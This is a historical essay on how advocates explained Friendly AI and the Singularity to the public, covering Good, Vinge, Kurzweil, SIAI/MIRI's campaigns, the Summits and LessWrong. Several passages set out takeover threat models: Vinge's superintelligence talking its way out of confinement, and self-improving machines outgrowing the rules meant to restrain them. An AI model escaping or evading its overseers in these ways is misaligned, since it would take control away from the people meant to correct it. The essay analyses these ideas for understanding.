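# Explaining Friendly AI and the Singularity to the public: what advocates tried and what it achieved

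## The ideas to be explained and what success would mean

Since the 1990s a small number of writers, researchers and organisations have tried to tell the public that machines may become more intelligent than humans. These advocates hold that such machines could end disease and poverty, and many add that the machines could also cause human extinction. The best-known name for the forecast is "the Singularity". "Friendly AI" was an early name for a proposed answer to the danger, an artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes. Advocates have made their case in essays, at conferences and on blogs, and later in popular books, open letters and films. Whether they succeeded depends on what they wanted people to understand and do, and advocates differed on both and changed their aims over time.

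### Three forecasts under one name

The central argument is much older than the campaign. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists a 1951 text by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that machines able to think would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In 1959 the British statistician Irving John Good described how this might happen, and he gave the argument its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine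 before the end of the century.

Researchers still use the term "intelligence explosion", but they specify more carefully which feedback loop it requires. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a case where AI improves only its own software, one where it must also improve chip technology, and one where it must speed up chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because only new models have to be trained, while the production loop is delayed by the time it takes to build factories.

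Good's paper opens hopefully, with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk, that people who quote Good's famous paragraph nearly always leave out both the hopeful opening and the condition. Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note written for a 1998 award but not read aloud at the ceremony, Good said that "survival" in his first sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

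The word "Singularity" in its present sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used it for the point at which existing models of the future stop working because something smarter than people is driving events. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it, not all of them through AI: computers that become aware and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Without a superhuman mind, he expected only a glut of technical riches.

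Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about controlling a superintelligent machine. He expected confinement to fail. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, within a few years of your own time you would surely think of helpful advice that also set you free. He thought rules built into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

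The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the Singularity to a mass readership as a result of exponential growth. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes it as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. Kurzweil holds that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. Ten doublings in a century multiply that pace by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which is roughly why he expects the twenty-first century to bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

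Kurzweil derives dates from curves of this kind. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that a working equivalent of the brain would need about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, expects that much computing to be available for around $1,000 by 2020, and sets the Singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning for the 2045 date. By the mid-2040s, the computing capacity that people produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and Kurzweil considers that change profound enough to count as the Singularity, unlike anything in the early 2030s. He has kept the date in a later book, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*.

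He predicts that by then people will have merged with their technology, leaving no line between human and machine. He calls the period neither utopian nor dystopian and devotes a chapter to its dangers. But he opens one passage with a quotation from Good that ends just before the condition that the machine be docile, so readers who learned about the intelligence explosion there did not see Good's warning.

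The three forecasts are similar enough that newspapers and readers treated them as one, which irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who sides with Good. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argued that the modest forms of the three ideas support one another but the strong forms conflict. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's argument, since progress would stop following the old trend once machines did the designing.

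Someone who says he believes in the Singularity may have accepted any of these three versions, and they differ in what he should do about it. If events beyond a certain point are wholly unknowable, it is hard to say what a safe design would look like. Vinge admitted that although people could still influence the starting conditions, the right way to do so might not be clear. If people merge with their machines, controlling a separate machine looks less pressing, though Kurzweil did write about protection from "unfriendly" AI. Good's version leads most directly to the question that later occupied the safety advocates, of what goals the first self-improving machine will have.

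### Superintelligence, Friendly AI and existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes it as the result of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Speed alone may not be enough to make a mind superintelligent. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind running very fast from a mind of a different quality, and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight.

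The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which promoted the idea of "Friendly AI", used the term for AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) give this definition in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It is narrower than the name suggests, and the term is easy to misread as meaning good manners or a robot that likes people. They expect danger to come from indifference rather than hatred or rebellion, because human survival uses energy and materials that a superintelligence with almost any goal could use for something else.

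Stability is the harder half of the definition. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate it with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that made him want to, because the result is bad by his present values. A machine that truly preferred human welfare should likewise decline to rewrite that preference, provided it can foresee the effects of its own changes. Adding a conscience to a machine with other aims is therefore not enough, and designers must find a mind that wants the right things from the start. It is also hard to specify the right things, since human values are complicated and they change. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that an AI with the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. They suggest that the machine learn values by studying people, and perhaps that it aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

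An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people, or something like them, survive in a ruined condition. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and described human-level minds used as components of larger machines. AI is one possible source of existential risk among several. Kurzweil's example of an existential threat already present in 2005 was an engineered virus.

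### The first organised advocates

SIAI was the first organisation to form around these ideas. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines site. In an early announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly, and that it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. SIAI therefore did not begin as a warning body. Because that early outreach was aimed at people building AI, it would be unfair to judge it by what the average voter thought.

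By 2010 the emphasis had moved. In their paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and that success requires society to "understand and respond to scientific evidence". SIAI later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Singularity Wars*, a post from around the time of the change, describes MIRI's goal as a good intelligence explosion and says it did not want to hurry the arrival of machine intelligence. Warning the public became MIRI's main work only years later.

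### From exposure to action

A message about superintelligence can fail at several stages before it has any effect. Exposure means only that someone has encountered the message. Understanding means they can repeat the claim roughly as the advocate made it. Belief means they judge the claim true, or likely enough to take seriously, and concern means it troubles them. Salience is how high the issue ranks among all the problems they name or act on; someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them without otherwise thinking about it. Action is anything done as a result, from giving money or changing career to passing a law or delaying a product.

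The science writer John Horgan's case shows that a person can come to understand an idea better and still not believe it. When he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he had heard of the Singularity but took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, and so misunderstood which version he believed in. Horgan admitted the mistake in a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He still counted Yudkowsky among the smart people who believe things Horgan finds preposterous.

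Advocates have not always allowed for that gap. When asked why more people did not see the changes ahead, Kurzweil blamed an inability to think in exponential terms and hoped his book would correct this. On this view, people disbelieve because they don't understand, and explaining the ideas will convince them. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about a failure at an earlier stage, when a reader sees a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and comes away with the impression that some nerds have found a religion, but with none of the three ideas.

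The steps need not come in order. People can worry about AI after a film without being able to state any argument, and an official can act because his minister told him to. A step can also have an effect the advocate doesn't intend. SIAI's founders believed in superintelligence and responded by setting out to build it, so belief without much fear can speed up what a later campaign wants to slow. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because whoever held back would lose the economic and military advantage to someone else. Good made the same point about competition in his 1998 note, but his belief and worry led to no public warning.

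### What different kinds of evidence can show

The advocates' own documents and their critics' replies are good evidence of what people said and hoped to achieve, but they cannot show that anyone else understood the message. Book sales, video views and press mentions give some idea of how many people a message reached, but they don't measure understanding and can count the same enthusiast many times.

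Theories of persuasion and the reasons people give for their opinions suggest why a message might work or fail. Both need testing, since people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Opinion polls with sound samples measure what a population thinks at a given date, but the answers vary with the wording of the questions, and a trend in the answers is not enough to establish what caused it.

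The best way to establish cause is a randomised experiment, which assigns people at random to different messages or to none, so that any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from what they read or saw. Many message tests, which compare how people respond to different wordings or themes, take this form. But they usually measure answers within minutes, from people who were paid to concentrate, and the effect may be gone in a week. Before-and-after studies are closer to ordinary life because they follow the audience of a real book, film or course, but they cannot easily separate its effect from that of the week's news. They also suffer from self-selection, since the people who turn up for a film about AI risk are not a fair sample of those who stay at home.

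Finally, individual cases are the only evidence that extends to action by companies and governments. A researcher who changed career, or a government that set up an institute, can sometimes identify the argument that prompted the decision. But a case cannot show what would have happened without that argument, or how many other people heard it and did nothing.

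## How Friendly AI was first explained, 1996 to 2005

Yudkowsky wrote most of the texts that first explained Friendly AI, and in the earliest of them he wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive as soon as possible. Over the next nine years, he and SIAI shifted their emphasis among the benefits, the danger and the engineering. They also changed their minds about who needed to hear about the subject. In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped that the general public might never have to take an interest, but in 2004 SIAI asked people to hand out flyers to cinema audiences.

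### Essays for people who already knew the subject

Yudkowsky learned about the Singularity from Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalls borrowing the book from a library and reading that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay *Staring Into the Singularity*.

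In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay to a mailing list and recommended it to everyone on Earth, particularly anyone who had heard the words "Transhuman" or "Singularity". He said the essay tried to convey how incomprehensible a smarter being would be and explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement contains no warning. Its call to hurry is also odd, because a reader who accepted that nobody can understand such beings could not judge whether hurrying towards them was wise.

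Two years later, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) addressed how an AI might improve itself. It grew out of an online colloquium in which Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, had accepted that someone would build a human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky answered with three quantities. Power is the raw computing available to the machine, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence lets it rewrite its own code to be more efficient. The outcome depends on how large each gain in intelligence is compared with the one before. If each gain is half as large as the last, the total never exceeds twice the first gain and the machine stalls, but if each is at least as large as the last, the process sustains itself.

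Yudkowsky expected a machine to stall before it reached human level. Once it understood its own design well enough to change it, he expected it to pass human level without stopping. He conceded that More might be right, since humans are all roughly equally intelligent, which could mean that minds tend to get stuck at that level. But people cannot redesign their own brains, so their history is a poor guide to a machine that can. To show why a "human-level" machine would already be more than human, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, and within a fraction of a second the machine would have examined a million moves.

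The essay was limited as a public explanation. Yudkowsky said at the start that he regretted writing it for people who knew the issues well enough to hold a position on them, and he constantly referred readers to a much longer technical document of his own.

### A plan to win over technophiles first

Yudkowsky set out how he wanted to spread the idea in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he revised the next year. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction was war fought with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, and he saw AI as the way to prevent it. He argued that people had to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to improve itself, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy everyone. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. He described this as a race that humanity could lose, and said he was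 trying to change the future rather than predict it.

The communications plan had three stages. At first he wanted only founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers. He estimated that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one useful helper, so he aimed at Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers, and at magazines of science fiction and technology culture. The next stage was to convert Silicon Valley through outlets such as *Wired*. The general public came last, and only if a public controversy looked likely or the movement had the means to fight one. He thought that "maybe we should" let the Singularity happen without ever becoming a matter of public policy, if that was possible. His ideal conditions included no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He doubted that the lack of public attention could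 last, because the idea was powerful and somebody else would spread it.

He proposed introducing newcomers to the subject in stages. A "first-step document", such as a magazine article, would reach people who had never heard of the Singularity and point them to fuller "second-step" web pages, which would point to the technical papers. He also graded readers by "shock level", meaning how advanced a technology they could contemplate comfortably, and advised writers not to raise a reader by more than two levels at once. An introductory article might say that smarter minds would work for the common good, but it should leave the scale of their work vague and not mention machines rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule.

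Yudkowsky saw that this could become deceptive, so he set a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave out how large the changes would be, but the risks, benefits and moral reasoning had to stay the same, so that someone who went on to read everything would not feel lied to by the first article. Writers could present the exciting parts first, but could not use a reader's attachment to those parts to persuade him that there were no risks. The rule protects readers who go on to read the rest, but does much less for the larger number who stop after one magazine article, which is how he expected most people to encounter the subject.

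He advised writers not to dangle "a big carrot, like eternal life or infinite wealth" when describing the benefits. People who distrusted technology already thought such things unnatural, and he believed that only a moral appeal could move them. He wanted writers to make readers feel the courage of facing the unknown and the joy of working to heal the world. He offered no evidence that this would work better, and later SIAI material didn't follow his advice.

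Yudkowsky wanted to keep politics out of the machine's design. He called the deep policy questions "ultimately, engineering questions" and thought that whoever knew the most about the seed AI should decide them. In his nightmare scenario, a board of funders loses its nerve when the machine is nearly ready and demands "unworkable Asimov Laws". He granted that engineers might make mistakes, but argued that if a vote among supporters could set the machine's goals, a government could set them too, and every television commentator would feel entitled to second-guess them. He was prepared to oppose regulation of AI, to evade it if it passed, and to move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

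After SIAI's founding in 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete. The reasons he gave were technical and organisational, and did not concern his views on the public. He said a small private team might now be enough, without an open-source industry around it.

### Creating Friendly AI

The plan defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and SIAI kept the definition. Explaining the Future, a website on future studies, attributes it to the institute nearly word for word. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog post that appears to copy the institute's own introduction, opens with the same definition and lists routes similar to Vinge's, adding brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the brain. The post describes "several independent technologies all heading in the direction of the Singularity". This is an argument from inevitability,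 since if one line of research failed, the others would continue. SIAI may have revised the text before it was copied in 2010, but it contrasts clearly with the race of 1999.

SIAI's main early statement was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which it launched on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky called it a "near-book-length explanation" and invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities". It runs to nearly 280 pages, including a glossary of about 46 pages and about 14 pages of frequently asked questions. He drew the questions from mailing lists over the years, so they came mostly from people who had already sought the subject out. For readers short of time, he recommended briefer introductions on the institute's website.

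The danger now came from AI itself. Yudkowsky wrote that the benefits of success and the harm from failure would both depend on how powerful the AI became, with no fixed limit. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". Most of the book is about design. He advised designers not to rely on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because either safeguard would fail as the machine improved, and to assume that they could not restrain it by force.

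Much of the book's explanation corrects ideas taken from fiction. The preface ends with a short passage on stories that cast AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, all of which Yudkowsky traced to the storytellers' own social instincts. In a chapter on anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that are not human, he called selfishness "an evolved trait" and a political rebellion by machines an absurdity. The chapter also has an interlude on film clichés, and an appendix sorts films into accurate and inaccurate depictions. Yet he also relied on films his readers had seen. His examples of AIs that were obviously not Friendly were the agents in *The Matrix* and Skynet in *Terminator 2*, films that had given audiences a clear picture of the bad outcome but, on his account, a wrong idea of its cause.

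One example in the book later became a standard warning. An AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. In 2001 Yudkowsky presented this as a sceptic's objection and gave a hopeful answer. He argued that the story horrifies people because they recognise at once that the machine has done wrong, and that if designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, it would recognise this too. His answer assumes that an AI that understands the judgement will also act on it, and ensuring that it does is the difficult part.

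Yudkowsky's usual quick summary of what a Friendly AI would bring still included the end of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In January 2002 he published *Singularity Fun Theory*, in which he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun, questions for readers who already expected things to go well.

### Whether the public was needed

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marked regulation with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had written his own book on safe superintelligence, attacked this position on two mailing lists, including SL4, which was named after the highest of Yudkowsky's shock levels. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that SIAI's neglect of politics was a fundamental error.

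He quoted two claims from the book. Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky also thought such rules unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make an AI Friendly.

Hibbard replied that researchers would not be the ones who decided. They might well make the breakthroughs, and many would want to serve everyone, but wealthy organisations would get the results by reading public journals, hiring the researchers, or buying their work. A government could also seize the work, and he recalled that in the 1970s officials had stopped researchers from publishing on cryptography. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, which individuals would not own. The owners would give these AIs their own values, which meant profit for companies and political and military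 power for governments. "Only a strong public movement driving government regulation", he wrote, could force such owners to protect the interests of all humans. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as regulators already dealt with unsafe cars and pollution.

Hibbard's more technical objections raised the same concern. SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so whoever built the machine could define them to suit themselves. *Creating Friendly AI* based its full definition of friendliness on what human minds have in common beneath their individual differences. Only a superintelligence could know enough people well enough to work that out. Until then, the machine would learn from values that its programmers chose, and their employers could influence that choice. Hibbard also thought that SIAI's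 model of intelligence gave too much weight to reasoning about probabilities and too little to learning from experience.

SIAI answered Hibbard on the mailing lists and asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, which he did. The request was fair, because an inspector would need definitions at least as exact as the ones Hibbard found missing in SIAI's guidelines. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, suggested that the two sides really disagreed about how fast machines would improve. Voters and legislators would have time to respond to slow improvement, but if the change took weeks, only the people building the machines could affect it.

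Hibbard accused SIAI's side of the debate of "contempt for the democratic process", citing messages from Yudkowsky and another participant, Samantha Atkins. He compared them to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Hibbard was a party to the quarrel, but Yudkowsky's earlier plan, in which he hoped politicians would not interfere, lends the charge some support. Other passages in the plan count against the charge. Yudkowsky wanted small donors to be able to take part because "It's Their Planet Too", and he distrusted concentrated power, including his own.

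Hibbard was right that large companies would own the machines, since they now build the most capable systems. That weakens SIAI's case for relying on the good sense of researchers, but it does not prove that a public movement would produce workable rules. In 2003, neither side had any evidence of what the public would think after hearing the issue explained.

### The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

A year later, SIAI tried to reach a wider audience with a website campaign timed to the release of *I, Robot*, which 20th Century Fox planned for 16 July 2004. The film was loosely connected with Isaac Asimov's stories, in which three laws govern robots. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In May, SIAI issued *3 Laws Unsafe*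 (2004), a call for volunteers for the campaign. The campaign would continue "the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws" and encourage critical, technical thinking about whether the laws were a real solution.

Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, had joined in March as only its second full-time employee. His press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), went out the day before the film opened. The website, asimovlaws.com, would carry articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog about the film and the Laws, a free newsletter and a reading list covering AI, brain science and nanotechnology. It also offered a flyer to print and hand out at screenings. The institute believed that if hundreds of people did this, it would noticeably raise awareness of AI ethics.

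Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people about the perils and promise" of AI research, and thought the constraints it portrayed were extremely dangerous. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, admitted that AI had a "dubious history of false starts", but said that growing computing power and knowledge of the brain would very likely lead to its creation. He credited Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about new technologies, with informing the public, and said that "much more awareness is now needed". Finally, the release said that enhancing intelligence ethically would help solve "disease and illness, poverty and hunger" more readily than other philanthropic causes. Yudkowsky had advised against this kind of promise of large benefits, and since it compares SIAI with other charities, it reads like an appeal to donors.

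The release never uses the term "Friendly AI" or mentions human extinction or self-improving machines, and "Singularity" appears only in the institute's name. Whether or not Emerson had the old plan in mind, his release suited its first step by keeping the shock low. But he was now trying to interest the wider public, which the plan had left until last. He asked for more thinkers to join the discussion but, unlike Hibbard, did not propose a law.

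### Why fixed rules fail

The case against the Laws predated SIAI's campaign. Asimov's own stories depend on the Laws failing, and *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), published in an engineering magazine, had examined their implications for information technology. SIAI's argument starts from the same point, that a rule followed to the letter can produce something nobody wants. In an article for the campaign site, Michael Ames applied this to the clause about inaction, arguing that a robot that truly allowed no human to come to harm would turn humanity into "a clutch of coddled infants".

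The obvious fix is to add exceptions. Yudkowsky had explained in *Creating Friendly AI* why people resist that. An absolute ban on killing has "a strong instinctive appeal", because any exception looks like a loophole for the machine to exploit. But the ban gives a doubtful answer when a doctor ends the life of a terminally ill patient at the patient's informed request. A designer who allows for that case will soon meet another, and no list of rules can cover every situation a powerful machine might face. If rules only restrain a machine that has other goals, they also depend on its never becoming clever enough to get round them, and self-improvement removes that safeguard.

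SIAI proposed to build a machine that understood the purpose of its rules. Yudkowsky explained the idea with an imaginary planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there, without anyone having programmed the answer. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had described the right thing incorrectly, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. If a later researcher found a better theory of friendliness, the AI would redesign itself to follow it.

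Yudkowsky presented this as an ideal, not a design, and admitted that the example was weak because he could not think of any interesting real issue that people argued entirely in such terms. When people disagree about what matters, more facts will not settle the question, and the machine needs some other way to choose. The theory was also changing as the campaign began. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), current as of May 2004, revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. It also warned that even the term "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The press release reduced all this to "advanced technical research for creating a mind that is humane in nature", and newcomers could learn very little from that about how the alternative would work.

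### What Slashdot readers made of it

The campaign spread quickly to other sites, mostly in Emerson's words. Boing Boing, a popular blog, printed his paragraph without comment. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, ran nearly the same text under the title *Singularity Institute on 3 Laws*. On a physics forum, a user called Ontoplankton linked to the site and drew the conclusion SIAI wanted, that people would have to deal with AI safety "in less simplistic ways". The liveliest discussion was on Slashdot, one of Yudkowsky's original targets. *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, posted there by tyleremerson and Carr, combined an announcement of the website with a reader's review of the film and drew 639 comments.

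Much of the thread is about the film itself, including Will Smith's acting, the soundtrack and how far the script had strayed from Asimov. The commenters who discussed Asimov's Laws mostly already agreed that they would not work, and several said that he had invented them so that his plots could break them. One commenter called the campaign website poorly organised. Another quoted the appeal to hand out flyers and imagined using it to pick up a date after the film.

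Readers often rejected the Laws for different reasons than SIAI did. Some treated the problem as ordinary bad software. One wrote that programmers could not yet prevent simple memory errors, so nobody should trust them to implement three very abstract rules. Another imagined a bug that multiplied the command to avoid harm by a negative number, making the robot try to kill as many people as it could. Better testing might fix such faults, but SIAI worried about a machine that worked exactly as its makers had specified. Other readers came closer to this concern. One asked whether a robot should pull the cigarette from a smoker's mouth. Another responded to the passage from Ames by pointing out that cultures disagree about what counts as mental harm, a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to learn human values.

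A few readers defended the Laws or drew different lessons. One argued that a capable robot would count the loss of freedom as a harm and so would not coddle anybody. Another thought smarter robots would be safer because they could foresee more accidents, nearly the opposite of SIAI's view. A third feared that people would deny machines their rights and provoke a revolt, a story that *Creating Friendly AI* had called absurd. Another observed that the defence industry would want robot soldiers and would immediately discard the first law. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* later made the same point about military funding and concluded that the ethics of the people behind the machines mattered more, a position closer to Hibbard's than to SIAI's.

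The thread is a poor sample of the public, since its readers knew science fiction and software well and chose to comment. Other people did make the mistake that SIAI set out to correct. In *On Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer reports that his readers kept asking about the Three Laws, which they thought were guiding real AI research. These readers had the most to learn from the campaign, but they were less likely to be reading Slashdot. In Slashdot's *Almost No One Out There Thinks That Isaac Asimov's Three Laws Could ...* (2019), commenters again called the Laws a literary device. The campaign deserves little credit for that, because Slashdot readers were already saying so on the day the film opened.

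## Summits, blogs and early critics, 2006 to 2013

After the film campaign, SIAI began building its own audience. It started an annual conference in 2006, and late that year Yudkowsky began writing for a blog about human reasoning. Both attracted programmers, scientists and donors, as well as some journalists and a few careful critics. The conference speakers covered future technology in general, and Yudkowsky had decided that readers should learn to think clearly before they judged his argument about machines, so much of what this audience heard or read was not about Friendly AI.

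### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit was held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. A month earlier, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the SL4 mailing list and urged members to reserve places quickly because seats were apparently going fast. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program announced the event jointly with SIAI, which gave the subject the backing of a university department. The institute's page on the conference, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as co-founders of the series.

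The speakers that year disagreed about a lot. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Kurzweil asked whether AI would go from human-level to superhuman suddenly (a hard takeoff) or gradually (a soft takeoff). The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks, Sebastian Thrun about self-driving cars, and Eric Drexler about nanotechnology. Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". The novelist Cory Doctorow presented a choice between the Singularity and a dark age, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried "to muse rationally" about the Singularity.

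Later Summits were just as broad. According to MIRI, they usually had about 25 speakers over two days, on subjects that included brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. A visitor could easily hear more about new technology in general than about how to make a superintelligence safe. The conference stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between there and New York.

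SIAI intended the Summits for more than one audience. In their 2010 summary paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues list them among the programmes that "engage outside research talent", whereas Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director in 2011, described them as aimed at the mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, valued them as a place to discuss and spread the ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Company founders and donors also met the institute's staff there. In 2011, SIAI staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the conference made a slight surplus.

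The press took some interest. The *San Francisco Chronicle* previewed the 2007 Summit as a public meeting on the future of AI, and in January 2011 National Public Radio broadcast a report on whether the Singularity was "humanity's last invention". SIAI held its last Summit on 13 and 14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) billed it as the leading conference of its kind. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) listed coverage by the BBC, the *Wall Street Journal*, The Verge and PolicyMic, and directed readers to online recordings of the full programme. Reliable attendance figures are lacking. The coverage and recordings must have reached many more people than the hall could hold, but a list of outlets does not show which of the 25 speakers their audiences remembered.

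### Teaching people to reason first

Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and wrote there about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Longterm Wiki describes his posts as part of his effort to build a field. They led to LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009. Readers call the main collection of the posts "the Sequences".

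Yudkowsky explained this indirect approach soon after LessWrong opened. He argued that some good causes, including his own, take a little more rationality than usual to appreciate. All such causes gain supporters if people reason better, so their advocates have a common interest in teaching people to do so. He said openly that this was one of the site's purposes.

His other reason applied specifically to catastrophes. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that society as a whole has to get through major technological risks, and that knowing which biases distort people's thinking about catastrophe would improve its chances. They cited an earlier chapter by Yudkowsky on those biases, which describes a study that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people's concern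 barely changes when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, telling them that a risk threatens billions of lives rather than thousands will not move them as much as it should.

In 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, a free serial novel in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. AI hardly comes into the story, but Muehlhauser called the novel a surprisingly successful way to get the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. His own online book, *Facing the Singularity*, follows the same order as the larger strategy. He begins with how he lost his Christian faith and came across Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, then devotes several short chapters to rational thinking before explaining why AI is dangerous.

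At least some readers understood the plan. In *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a LessWrong user described the site as a way to make people more rational so that they would then see why AI risk mattered. The plan had many steps, however, and people could drop out at any of them. One commenter on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) had a friend, an accounting and finance student, who had recently started reading the Harry Potter story and occasionally read LessWrong. When the friend heard that someone had stolen money from SIAI, he applied the careful thinking that the site recommended and asked whether an outside accountant audited the books. He found no sign that one did, said he would never donate to such an organisation, and advised the commenter not to either.

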